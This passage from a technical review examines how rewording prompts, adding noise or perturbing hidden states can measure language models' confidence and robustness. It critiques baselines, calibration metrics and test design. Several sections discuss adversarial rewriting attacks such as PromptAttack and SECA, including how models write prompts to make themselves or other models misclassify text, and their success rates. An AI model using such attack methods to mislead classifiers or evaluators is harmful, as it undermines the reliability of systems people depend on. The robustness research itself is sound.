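| Llama-2-13B | 0.508 / 0.492 / 0.500 | 0.462 / 0.125 / 0.753 | 0.441 / 0.154 / 0.784 |

Yang and colleagues measure their headline gains against the first column, where every answer gets a confidence of 100%. That baseline has an AUROC of 0.5, which almost any informative score would beat. Repeated sampling is a fairer baseline, and expansion still has a higher AUROC than repeated sampling on all three models.

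However, expansion lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 14 points, and this may inflate its AUROC. A rewording that garbles an easy question tends to scatter the votes and make a wrong answer win. The method then gives that wrong answer a low score, which counts as a success even though the garbled rewordings caused the error. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings completely destroyed a question's meaning, because accuracy fell slightly as they added more rewordings.

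The Brier score takes such losses into account, so a method can't improve it by making answers worse. It averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, and lower is better. The best rewording rule had a lower Brier score than repeated sampling in only four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and by more than 0.01 in just one.

Yang and colleagues also combined the two methods by sampling the answers to reworded questions. Compared with sampling alone, this raised AUROC for the two 7-billion-parameter models under every rule and on every dataset, but lowered it every time for Llama-2-13B. They advise users to test rewording on their own model and task first, which seems right.

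### SPUQ: changing the wording and the temperature

SPUQ keeps the original answer and asks how well it survives. The tester makes $k$ perturbed versions of the prompt by paraphrasing it, adding dummy tokens such as extra question marks, or changing the system message (the standing instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant"). One request to a writer model returns all the paraphrases. The tester can also raise the temperature for the perturbed runs. With $x_0$ and $y_0$ the original prompt and answer, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ the perturbed ones, the confidence score is

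$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(x_0,x_i)\, s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(x_0,x_i)}$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two texts. For short answers, it can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The weights $s(x_0,x_i)$ are meant to reduce the influence of bad paraphrases. In the Australian example, they change the score for "Sydney" only from 0.40 to 0.41. The unfair rewording has a weight of 0.88, higher than the 0.80 of a fair one that uses more words, so the weighting gives little protection.

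Gao and colleagues show how rewording can expose a confident error. They asked GPT-3, "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" It answered "No" with a probability of 92%, although Jay-Z is much older. GPT-3 then answered "Yes" to two paraphrases of the question and "No" to two others, so the agreement score was 0.5. It gave each of these four answers a probability between 83% and 97%. Averaging the probabilities of all five answers would have given a confidence of 92%, which would not have shown that the answers contradicted one another.

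Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on four question-answering datasets. On average, SPUQ's calibration error was about 50% lower than the baselines'. On news summaries, ChatGPT's error was 0.406 with plain sampling and 0.209 with SPUQ. The benefit leveled off at about five perturbed prompts.

The 50% can't be credited to rewording alone. SPUQ used 30 questions with known answers to choose its settings, and in the published example for GPT-4, the best setting always raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 or 2.0. A higher temperature makes the answers vary more and lowers the confidence scores, which by itself improves the calibration of an overconfident model. Comparing SPUQ with plain sampling at the same higher temperature would isolate the effect of the paraphrases.

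### Inv-Entropy: from the answers back to the questions

Inv-Entropy takes the similarities among all the questions and all the answers into account. Song and colleagues had ChatGPT write nine paraphrases of each question, which makes ten versions with the original. They turn the similarities $a$ into probabilities:

$$P_x[i,j] = \frac{a(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_k a(x_i,x_k)}, \qquad P_y[i,j] = \frac{a(y_i,y_j)}{\sum_k a(y_i,y_k)}$$

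Now imagine a random walk over the ten question–answer pairs. From pair $i$, the walk steps to a pair with a similar answer, using $P_y$, and then to a pair with a similar question, using $P_x$. Let $r_i$ be the chance that the walk ends where it began. Song and colleagues treat it as the probability of question $i$ given its answer, and their score is

$$H = -\sum_i r_i \log r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_k P_y[i,k]\,P_x[k,i]$$

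A higher $H$ means more uncertainty. To account for random sampling, they collect several answers to each version, repeatedly draw one answer per version, compute $H$ for each draw, and average the results.

In a simplified case where any two different questions have a similarity of 0.5, scattered answers raise $H$, as they should. If all ten answers are the same, each walk has a 10% chance of returning to its start, and $H$ is 2.30. If the ten answers have nothing in common, the chance rises to 18% and $H$ to 3.10.

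An ordinary conditional entropy would instead be highest for a perfectly consistent model, because ten identical answers give no information about which question produced them. In this example, it would be 2.30 for identical answers and 2.27 for scattered ones. The published formula avoids this problem because it adds up only the chances of returning to the start and leaves out the rest of each distribution.

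The formula also needs varied questions. If the similarity between any two questions is 0.95 instead of 0.5, the two values of $H$ are 2.30 and 2.36, so the measure barely distinguishes the two cases when the questions are close, faithful paraphrases.

In tests on GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC of any method on all five datasets, from 0.695 on school arithmetic to 0.788 on trivia. On four of them, it led the best method from outside the paper by 0.01 to 0.06, and each score was published with a margin of about ±0.05. It led clearly on MMLU, with 0.780 against 0.648, but its score there dropped to 0.604 without the repeated answers, so that lead depended on repetition as well as rewording.

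One of the competing methods also looks misconfigured. Kernel Language Entropy, which scores repeated samples, had an AUROC between 0.33 and 0.36 on every dataset. A score consistently that far below 0.5 is informative but reversed, and flipping its sign would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67.

### GAAP: breeding more varied questions

Song and colleagues also designed GAAP, a genetic algorithm that produces more varied questions than ChatGPT does. It is a word-swapping program in the tradition of TextFooler, so no language model writes the text. It works as follows:

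1. A program picks out the question's key words.
2. GAAP makes a first generation of questions, each with one key word deleted or replaced by a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term from WordNet, a dictionary database.
3. It selects parents at random, favoring questions that are more similar to the original.
4. It cuts two parents at the same point and swaps their endings.
5. It replaces or deletes another word in each of the new questions, and adds them all to the parents to form the next generation.
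6. It repeats this until it reaches a set number of generations, or until even the most similar question falls below a similarity of 0.7.

The final set is a random sample from early and late generations. The similarity threshold of 0.7 only determines when the algorithm stops. It doesn't remove individual questions, so a question with a similarity of 0.5 can enter the sample as long as another in its generation is above 0.7.

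The published example starts from a question about which golfer won both the British and US Opens in 1982. Four of the ten perturbed versions replace "golfer" with "driver", and two replace it with "medalist". One contains the phrase "US Open high_status". A well-informed model could still work out the answer from the rest of the question, but these rewordings aren't equivalent to the original, so a changed answer to one of them would be weak evidence of uncertainty.

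Nevertheless, when Song and colleagues compared GAAP with ChatGPT's paraphrases on three datasets, GAAP gave Inv-Entropy a higher AUROC on all of them, for both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. This may be because the formula needs varied questions. Damaged questions may also help rank answers, if a model keeps a well-known answer despite the damage but changes a guess. That would make GAAP useful for producing a confidence score, even though its questions would not be a valid test of whether a model answers equivalent questions consistently.

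### How do they compare with plain repetition?

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only the text a model produces. The tests that include SPUQ and Inv-Entropy cover four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5-mini, and three datasets with open-ended answers, with 500 questions per dataset. Repeated sampling used five answers to the same question, while SPUQ and Inv-Entropy used the original question and four rewordings. The table shows averages over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

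| Method | What the model receives | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Same question, five times | 0.783 | 0.151 |
| Degree Matrix | Same question, five times | 0.782 | 0.135 |
| Semantic Embedding Uncertainty | Same question, five times | 0.765 | 0.208 |
| Semantic Entropy | Same question, five times | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| SPUQ | Five wordings | 0.776 | 0.145 |
| Inv-Entropy | Five wordings | 0.756 | 0.120 |
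| Verbalized Probability Distribution | One request for several answers with probabilities | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Same method, repeated | The same request, five times | 0.825 | 0.086 |

Rewording had no clear advantage over repeated sampling. Five of the nine repeated-sampling methods in the study had a higher AUROC than SPUQ, and all nine had a higher AUROC than Inv-Entropy. In Wu and colleagues' averages for the methods they compared with C3, paraphrasing also scored slightly below self-consistency, though some of those figures are unreliable. Inv-Entropy had the lowest calibration error of the rewording and repeated-sampling methods, but Wang and Zhang give AUROC more weight because many of these methods need an extra step to convert their scores into probabilities.

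How a method compares answers matters at least as much as how it gets them. SelfCheckGPT and Degree Matrix use an entailment model to check whether answers support or contradict each other. SPUQ, as tested here, uses the cosine similarity of embeddings, which can rate two answers as close even if they give different dates. Semantic Embedding Uncertainty, the most similar repeated-sampling method, also averages cosine similarities. SPUQ's AUROC is about one point higher, which is a rough estimate of how much rewording adds. Combining reworded questions with an entailment model might do better still, but the study doesn't include that combination.

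The averages may also understate how well rewording works for some models. On GPT-5-mini, SPUQ and Inv-Entropy had the two highest average AUROCs of these 11 methods, at 0.769 and 0.758, against 0.750 for the best repeated-sampling method, though differences this small could easily be due to chance. Inv-Entropy was also run with four rewordings instead of nine and apparently only one answer to each, and Song and colleagues' own results were worse on every dataset when they left out repeated answers.

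Wang and Zhang rate both repeated sampling and rewording as medium on a cost scale of low, medium and high. Counting requests gives a finer comparison. Repeated sampling took five requests to the target model. SPUQ takes the same five plus at least one to the model that writes the paraphrases, and checking each paraphrase would add more. The full version of Inv-Entropy uses ten questions and sends each several times, so three answers per question would mean 30 requests. All of these requests can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't lower the cost.

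One strong method in the table needs only a single request, which asks the model to list several possible answers, with probabilities that add up to 1 and an option for "none of the above". Its AUROC was within half a point of SPUQ's. Self-reported confidence did worse in Wu and colleagues' tests, where a plain rating was close to useless, so the form of the request evidently matters. SteerConf had the highest average AUROC, at 0.826. It also perturbs the prompt, but it keeps the question the same and varies the instructions about how cautious to be.

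### Perturbing the model instead of the question

A tester with access to a model's internal numbers can perturb those instead of rewording the question. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) introduced CCPS, which perturbs the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model computes its next token. For each token of an answer, CCPS pushes this state in the direction that makes the token less likely, in five steps of increasing size. Its measurements include how large a push it takes to make another token the most likely. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns these measurements into a confidence score.

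On four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, CCPS had a calibration error about 55% lower than the strongest earlier method and an AUROC 6 points higher. The earlier methods also used a model's internals or further training, so the result doesn't show how CCPS compares with rewording. CCPS is also trained on marked answers, which helps its calibration, while a simple agreement score has no such training.

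*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to find the doubtful step within a chain of reasoning. The method adds slight noise to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, and measures how much the probability of each later token changes. In one puzzle about football players swapping positions, Llama wrongly wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder. Noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696. In the same response, the word "At" had a probability of only 0.252, but noise barely changed it. The model had several good ways to begin that sentence, so the low probability reflected a choice of words rather than doubt about the facts.

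When each method could flag only 10% of a response, a version that chooses the noise adversarially located the first wrong step in 34% to 45% of flawed responses, depending on the model and task, compared with 25% to 31% for the best earlier method.

Neither method needs a writer model or risks a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning. But both need access that commercial services rarely give, and CCPS also needs a set of marked answers for training. Their results are also harder to interpret, because a person can read two versions of a question and judge whether they mean the same thing, but can't do this with a perturbed hidden state. Wen and colleagues let the model continue from the noisy embeddings and found that the text stayed coherent and on topic, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that the noise left the question's meaning unchanged.

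## Does it matter which model writes the test?

Testers who can't see inside a model have to perturb its text. The easiest way to do this is to have the target model write the changes itself, which takes only ordinary requests and no second model. If the model can identify some of its own weak points, it can also target them. But a model that writes poorly will produce an easy test, and the test is unlikely to expose a mistake that the model also makes when writing it.

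Suppose the same model writes, checks and answers the test questions, and it mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia. It might reword "What is the capital of Australia?" as "Which port city is Australia's capital?" It would then approve the rewording and answer "Sydney" to both questions. The rewording is unfair, since Canberra is inland, and the answer is wrong, but the test would record the answer as stable.

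Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured how far shared mistakes can inflate a score. They had each of seven models supply the answer key for a set of human-written questions, then graded the model against its own key. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of the seven. Using the model's own key raised this ratio by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding, or about five and three percentage points if the average accuracy is 50%. A perturbation test with a human answer key avoids this error, but the risk returns if the target also decides which rewordings are fair.

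### Do models know their own weaknesses?

PromptAttack prompts a model to rewrite a text so that the same model will misclassify it. Xu and colleagues also tried the resulting prompts on other models. The table gives the average attack success rates in percent. The BERT and RoBERTa models had been trained on each task.

| Writer | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
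| GPT-3.5, with examples | 48.34 | 64.91 | 73.84 | 36.89 | 34.26 |
| Llama-2-7B, without examples | 38.15 | 50.82 | (see below) | 28.47 | 25.32 |

GPT-3.5's prompts fooled both Llama models more often than they fooled GPT-3.5. They also fooled each Llama model more often than that model's own prompts did, which succeeded 50.82% of the time on the 7B model and 63.20% on the 13B model. This was true on all six sets of test questions.

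The missing figure is published as 63.20%, but it and the six results it is based on are identical to those for Llama-2-13B attacking itself. One set of numbers was probably copied by mistake, so these results can't be used as evidence of transfer.

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B each wrote attack prompts for both models, and their prompts worked slightly less well on themselves than on each other. The two self-attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 51.5% for the two attacks on the other model. Both averages include each model once as a writer and once as a target, so general differences in writing skill and fragility cancel out. If the models had useful knowledge of their own weaknesses, the self-attacks should have succeeded more often. The simplest explanation of all four results is that GPT-3.5 wrote stronger attacks and was harder to fool.

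This is too little evidence to rule out self-knowledge. Only two models wrote the prompts, and they used different versions of the attack. Xu and colleagues also chose from the nine variants of each text separately for each target, so a variant that failed on GPT-3.5 could still count as a success on Llama. Better evidence of self-knowledge would be prompts that repeatedly break the answers of the model that wrote them but not those of equally capable models. The published averages can't show whether such prompts exist.

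Adding examples to the attack prompt made GPT-3.5 better at writing attacks and made both Llama models worse. The 7B model got worse largely because its output was badly formatted, so this difference doesn't show that GPT-3.5 has better self-knowledge.

A high transfer rate can also be a warning sign, because every competent model should change its answer if a rewriting really turns a negative review into a positive one. GPT-3.5's film reviews succeeded in 75% to 90% of cases across all five targets, including 78% against the BERT model trained to classify such reviews. On the other tasks, the rate against BERT was between 22% and 33%. This supports the earlier suspicion that many of the reviews had changed their meaning. Self-knowledge still shows no advantage when the film reviews are left out, since self-written prompts remain about two points behind.

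### Does added context have to fit the question?

Writing skill should matter less for noise prompts, because the writer only has to produce something harmless. Wu and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with C3, their method of comparing answers with and without an added sentence. GPT-4.1 wrote the added sentences for each question in one version, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote them in another. A third version used random snippets of similar length from RedPajama, a large collection of web text.

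| Source of added text | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-consistency) | 0.393 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.166 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.235 | 0.833 |
| Random web text | 0.247 | 0.801 |

Random text improved calibration nearly two thirds as much as GPT-4.1's perturbations did, but it hardly helped with ranking answers. Its AUROC was only 0.009 higher than self-consistency's, and it did slightly worse than self-consistency on two other ranking measures, one focused on finding correct answers and the other on finding errors.

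The results only weakly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that added text is more useful when it stays on topic. Qwen3-8B's sentences were also on topic and written for each question, yet using them gave a calibration error only 0.012 lower than using random text. Most of GPT-4.1's calibration advantage over random text remains when it is compared with Qwen3-8B, so topic alone can't explain it. Qwen3-8B's sentences gave the best ranking of answers, but with about 200 questions, AUROC gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 could be due to chance.

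Better calibration on SimpleQA is also weak evidence of better sentences, because almost anything that lowers the scores there improves calibration. On an easy benchmark, text that makes the answers less stable could make calibration worse. Wu and colleagues compared the three sources only on SimpleQA.

Shuffling GPT-4.1's sentences, so that each question gets sentences written for another one, would show whether writing them for a particular question matters. If the results stayed the same, a tester could write one pool of sentences and reuse it for every question. Text not written for the question also makes the test more valid because it is less likely to contain a hint. For example, a writer asked for something about Australia's capital may well mention Sydney.

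A faster writer saves a limited amount of computing time. Qwen3-8B took 32.36 minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor to produce 6,000 accepted sentences, 30 for each of 200 questions. That is about ten seconds per question, while sampling web text takes almost no time. The same sentences can be reused for every model tested, but C3 also needs 60 answers per question from each model, or 192,000 answers for 16 models.

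GPT-4.1 was the only target model in the main experiments that was tested with sentences it had written itself. On average across all 16 models, C3 ranked answers better than self-consistency on SimpleQA, HumanEval and FActScore, but for GPT-4.1 it ranked them slightly worse on all three. GPT-4.1's sentences may have disturbed it less than they disturbed other models. A strong model may also gain less from the test, and self-consistency already had a perfect AUROC for GPT-4.1 on FActScore, so C3 could not improve on it there. Testing GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-8B's sentences would help separate these explanations.

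### Why self-written tests can't rank models

A test that a model writes for itself mixes its skill as a writer with its sturdiness as a target. Let $s_{wt}$ be the attack success rate when writer $w$ attacks target $t$. A simple model is

$$s_{wt} = m + a_w + b_t + d\,[w = t]$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_w$ is how much stronger than average the writer's attacks are, $b_t$ is how much more fragile than average the target is, and $d$ is any extra success from attacking oneself. The bracket is 1 if the writer and target are the same model and 0 otherwise. A self-written test gives only the sum $m + a_t + b_t + d$. A low rate can mean that the model is sturdy or that it writes weak attacks, and no number of extra questions will separate the two.

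PromptAttack's results show that having each model write its own test can reverse a ranking. With examples in the attack prompt, these self-attacks broke 40% of Llama-2-7B's answers and 48% of GPT-3.5's. Without examples, they broke 51% of Llama-2-7B's and 43% of GPT-3.5's. When both models faced the same test prompts, GPT-3.5 was more robust whether GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-7B wrote them. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is the more robust model, and the shared prompts are much better evidence for that than the self-attacks.

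In SelfPrompt, Pei and colleagues filtered the paraphrases for fluency and similarity so that tests written by different models would be of comparable quality. But the filter doesn't measure difficulty. An exact copy of a fluent sentence would pass the filter with a perfect similarity score, even though it wouldn't test anything.

The results on the biological graph suggest that some of the tests were very weak. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both did better on their own "adversarial" paraphrases than on the original sentences in all four conditions, by 0.8 to 4.8 points. We can learn little from these attacks about which of the two models is harder to fool.

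### Every writer against every target

The remedy is to have every model write a test for every question and give every test to every model. Each writer gets the same instructions and the same number of attempts. A single checker from outside the group decides which perturbations are valid without seeing the targets' answers. Averaging over the writers shows how fragile each target is, and averaging over the targets shows how strong each writer is. Comparing results on self-written tests with the rest gives an estimate of $d$.

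Leaving out each model's own test when ranking the targets would give the best writer an unfair advantage, because it would be the only target not scored on the hardest test. A tester should either keep the full grid or estimate the writers' effects and correct for them.

A shared checker can still be less reliable on one writer's tests than on another's. In *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (2026), models evaluated exam questions that other models had written, and an evaluator's reliability depended partly on which model's questions it was judging. People should therefore review a sample from each writer, because an overall error rate could hide a checker that passes too many of one writer's tests. They should also measure the quality of the tests, because *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a judge that gives its own outputs higher scores may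 look biased when those outputs are simply better.

A small pilot in *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. The benchmark uses decisions from real research projects in which a senior researcher corrected an AI agent's plan. A model must choose between the original plan and the corrected one. For the pilot, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 each wrote up the options for the same 13 decisions, and all three answered every version. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the models could also read the project's files.

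| Writer | Astra answers | Opus answers | Grok answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 42.3 | 19.2 | 11.5 |
| Opus | 53.8 | 42.3 | 34.6 |
| Grok | 50.0 | 34.6 | 23.1 |

If each model had answered only the version it wrote, Astra and Opus would have tied at 42.3%, because Astra's version was the hardest for all three models. When both answered the same version, Astra always led Opus, by 12 to 23 points.

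After differences in writing and answering ability cancel out, the models scored about two points higher on their own versions than on each other's. The gap was about six points when they saw only the two plans, without the files. With 26 answers per cell, both gaps could easily be due to chance. The writers' versions may also have differed in substance, not just wording, and an independent checker would have to rule that out.

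Yuan and colleagues ran a larger grid, in which seven models each wrote complete benchmarks and were tested on all of them. On its own benchmark, a model's accuracy relative to the average was 0.103 higher in mathematics than on a human-written one, and 0.058 higher in language understanding. Most of this advantage came from the wrong answer keys described above. To isolate the effect of style, they had each model paraphrase human-written questions and kept the human answer key, which is nearly a perturbation test. A model's relative accuracy rose by only 0.021 in mathematics and 0.006 in language understanding, or about one point and a third of a point if the average accuracy is 50%. A model's own phrasing therefore seems to make a test slightly easier for that model, if it has any effect. These were ordinary paraphrases, however, and a model instructed to write versions that it would answer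 wrongly might make the test harder for itself.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) show why the checker should be independent. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and then had all three translate every text into English. The table shows how many places higher, on average, a model ranked on its own test than on the other models' tests.

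| Model | Same model writes and judges | Same model writes, separate metric judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.261 | 0.124 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.294 | 0.239 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.550 | 0.093 |

Scoring with the separate metric, a translation-quality score unrelated to the three models, reduced each model's advantage but didn't remove it. Some of the remaining advantage may come from bad writing. In an analysis of Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. These were new texts in unusual languages, so the effect may be a different size for rewordings of English questions.

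None of these studies combines model-written perturbations, a full grid and an independent check of meaning. A tester who only wants to rank models can give them all the same checked prompts from a writer that isn't being ranked. The full grid is necessary to find out whether the ranking depends on the writer, or whether a model is especially good at breaking its own answers.

Attacks that search, such as SECA, choose which rewordings to keep based on the target model's answers. The resulting prompts are therefore selected against that model, even if a model outside the comparison wrote them. A fair comparison would either run an equally long search against each target or guide the search with a model that isn't being ranked.

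## What does it show when an answer changes or holds?

A stress test records whether a model gave the same answer to both versions of a question. Someone deciding whether to rely on the original answer also has to infer that a changed answer was poorly supported. That inference depends on four premises, any of which can be false.

| Premise | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts have the same correct answer | The perturbation was invalid | Someone who had no part in the search compares the prompts |
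| The answers differ more than repeated answers to one prompt would | Ordinary sampling | Ask the original question as often as the new one |
| The two replies differ in meaning | An answer-matching error | Compare meanings, and have people read a sample |
| A well-supported answer would survive this change | The model misread the new wording | Try other fair rewordings |

If all four premises hold, the tester has found a real weakness in the original answer.

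Invalid perturbations are common, since even SECA's checker passed many rewordings that people rejected. Rewording the instructions around a question can also produce them. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) studied whether model judges change their verdicts when the judging instruction is reworded. They had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that was right both times appeared to contradict itself.

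The last premise is easy to overlook. A person who knows that p is 12 can still get a convoluted version of the equation wrong, and this wouldn't make the first answer doubtful. Faghih and colleagues found that models often got at least one rewording right after missing the original, and concluded that the models contained the knowledge but didn't retrieve it reliably, though more rewordings also mean more chances for a lucky guess. If the answer changes under one convoluted wording but holds under ten plain ones, the model probably misread the convoluted one. If the answer varies across plain wordings, the original was probably a guess or only slightly favored over the alternatives.

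### How many tries did the original get?

If a model answers wrongly with probability $q$ on each try, the chance of at least one wrong answer in $n$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For a model that is wrong 2% of the time on the unchanged prompt, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 87% |

An attack that succeeds on 45% of such questions, with 30 tries at each, therefore does no better than asking the original question 30 times. Its success rate has to be compared with the rate for 30 tries on the original, which is why Liang and colleagues reported both for SECA.

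Even with a matched baseline, rates over 30 tries are hard to interpret because a small change in the error rate per try can shift them a lot. If the error rate per try rises from 2% to 3%, the chance of at least one error in 30 tries rises from about 45% to 60%.

To compare two wordings of a question, a tester can draw 30 answers to each and count the errors. Suppose the original produces one wrong answer and the rewording produces four. If the wording made no difference, at least four of those five errors would still fall on the rewording about 18% of the time. If the counts were one and seven, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. But if the tester tried 100 rewordings and kept the one with the most errors, some of its extra errors are due to luck. The tester can correct for this by drawing 30 fresh answers to the chosen rewording and counting only those.

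Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness but hides how much the rewording shifted the model's probabilities. A tiny shift that changes the answer when two options were almost equally likely looks the same in the results as a large shift that changes an answer the model strongly favored. If the options were almost equally likely, that is a good reason to distrust the answer, but we learn little about the rewording from the change.

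Bellibatlu and colleagues controlled for sampling by showing each judge every item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. They measured how often the judge gave the same judgment under the same instruction and how often it did so across the two, then took the difference. If a judge's agreement is 96% under the same instruction and 90% across wordings, rewording reduces agreement by 6 percentage points.

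As with C3's formula, a judge that guesses at random looks perfectly steady, because rewording can't make it any less consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

Across 25 judges and 880 items, rewording reduced agreement beyond this noise on all four tasks. The reduction was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, roughly three times that of the next-highest task.

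*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the tool use of AI agents, includes a less direct control. One judge's average alignment score varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures, but changing the prompt format moved it by more than 5 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the shift in the average, though single verdicts may still have varied. When a different judge assessed a different model, the format effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction.

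### Does rigid scoring create the changes?

A scoring program that checks for "12" may mark "a dozen" as wrong. If a model writes "12" under one wording of a prompt and "a dozen" under another, the program records a change even though the two answers mean the same thing. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier studies came from this kind of scoring.

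One study ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. On multiple-choice questions, the rigid scoring method ignored written replies and took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model read the written replies instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

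Rankings of four open models on that benchmark also became steadier across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods gave nearly the same result. This is strong evidence that poor scoring can make a model's average accuracy look unstable.

But the human check in the same paper found that many individual answers changed even though the averages stayed steady. People marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. So even with human marking, the answers to about a quarter of the questions switched between right and wrong. The models always chose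 their most probable token, so ordinary sampling can't explain much of this either.

Hua and colleagues present the 73% as further evidence of stability, which is reasonable when comparing benchmark scores, but it is a warning to anyone relying on one answer. Even the highest figure, 88% on SimpleQA, is less reassuring than it looks, because the model tested, GPT-4.1-mini, got only about 16% of SimpleQA right in Faghih and colleagues' experiments. Most of its steady answers were therefore probably wrong.

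Faghih and colleagues give a fuller answer because they reworded the questions themselves, checked the rewordings and used deterministic decoding. Across 13 models, average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less, but on up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% on the original wordings and 52.7% by majority vote, but the two results differed on 16.5% of the questions.

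Some of these differences are between a wrong answer and no answer. Responses to the factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 was right on 9.1% of the original questions and 6.8% by majority vote, so at most 15.9% of questions could have gained or lost a correct answer. The reported mismatch was 21.8%, so the model must have switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer on at least 5.9% of the questions.

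Replacing a rigid program with a judge model also introduces the judge's own errors. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested ways of combining verdicts from several wordings of the judging prompt. The verdicts matched human scores best under a rule that kept only items on which more than half of the wordings agreed. On one dataset, this rule gave a correlation with human scores of 0.63, against 0.54 for a plain average.

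Part of that gain probably comes from dropping the hard items. When the method used the average for items without a consensus instead of dropping them, it did worse than the plain average on two of the three datasets. A tester can still use disagreement between judging prompts to decide which answers a person should read.

### Worst case and typical case

Let $e(w)$ be the chance that the model answers wrongly when the question has the wording $w$, let $P(w)$ be how often people use that wording, and let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid wordings. Then

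$$\text{typical error} = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}} P(w)\,e(w), \qquad \text{worst-case error} = \max_{w \in \mathcal{V}} e(w)$$

An adversarial search looks for the worst case, and finding a failure leaves $P(w)$ unknown. If it finds no failure, the worst case may still be bad, because the search covers only a small part of $\mathcal{V}$. An average over noise prompts or ordinary paraphrases estimates the typical error if the perturbations resemble what people write.

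Suppose one valid wording of a question always makes the model answer incorrectly, and one user in 1,000 chooses it. For someone who asks once, that adds a 0.1% risk of a wrong answer. A service that answers the question a million times will give about 1,000 wrong answers because of it. An attacker who knows the wording can cause the error every time.

The typical error is therefore the right measure for choosing between two assistants for everyday questions, or for deciding whether to check an answer by hand. The worst case matters when someone has a reason to choose the wording, such as an applicant writing to an automated screening system, or when even a rare error would be unacceptable.

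Faghih and colleagues report both average and strict accuracy. If the model gets four of a question's five wordings right, the question scores 0.8 on average accuracy and zero on strict accuracy. Strict accuracy depends heavily on the number of wordings, so strict scores are comparable only between tests that use the same number. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each wording gets all five right 77% of the time, but all 20 right only 36% of the time.

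Comparing accuracy on individual wordings with accuracy by majority vote also shows whether failures are isolated. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original questions and 89.7% of all wordings correctly, but a majority vote across each question's wordings was correct 93.6% of the time. Most of the losses were isolated failures that the other wordings outvoted. Some could also come from invalid paraphrases.

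### Grading perturbations by severity

A test can also measure how much perturbation it takes to change an answer. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) perturbed 100 school arithmetic problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Of the 5,673 resulting versions, 4,473 passed automatic checks. Four models answered each of those once and each original problem three times.

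The table gives accuracy in percent, with more weight on versions whose text changed more.

| Perturbation | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Changed formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
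| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
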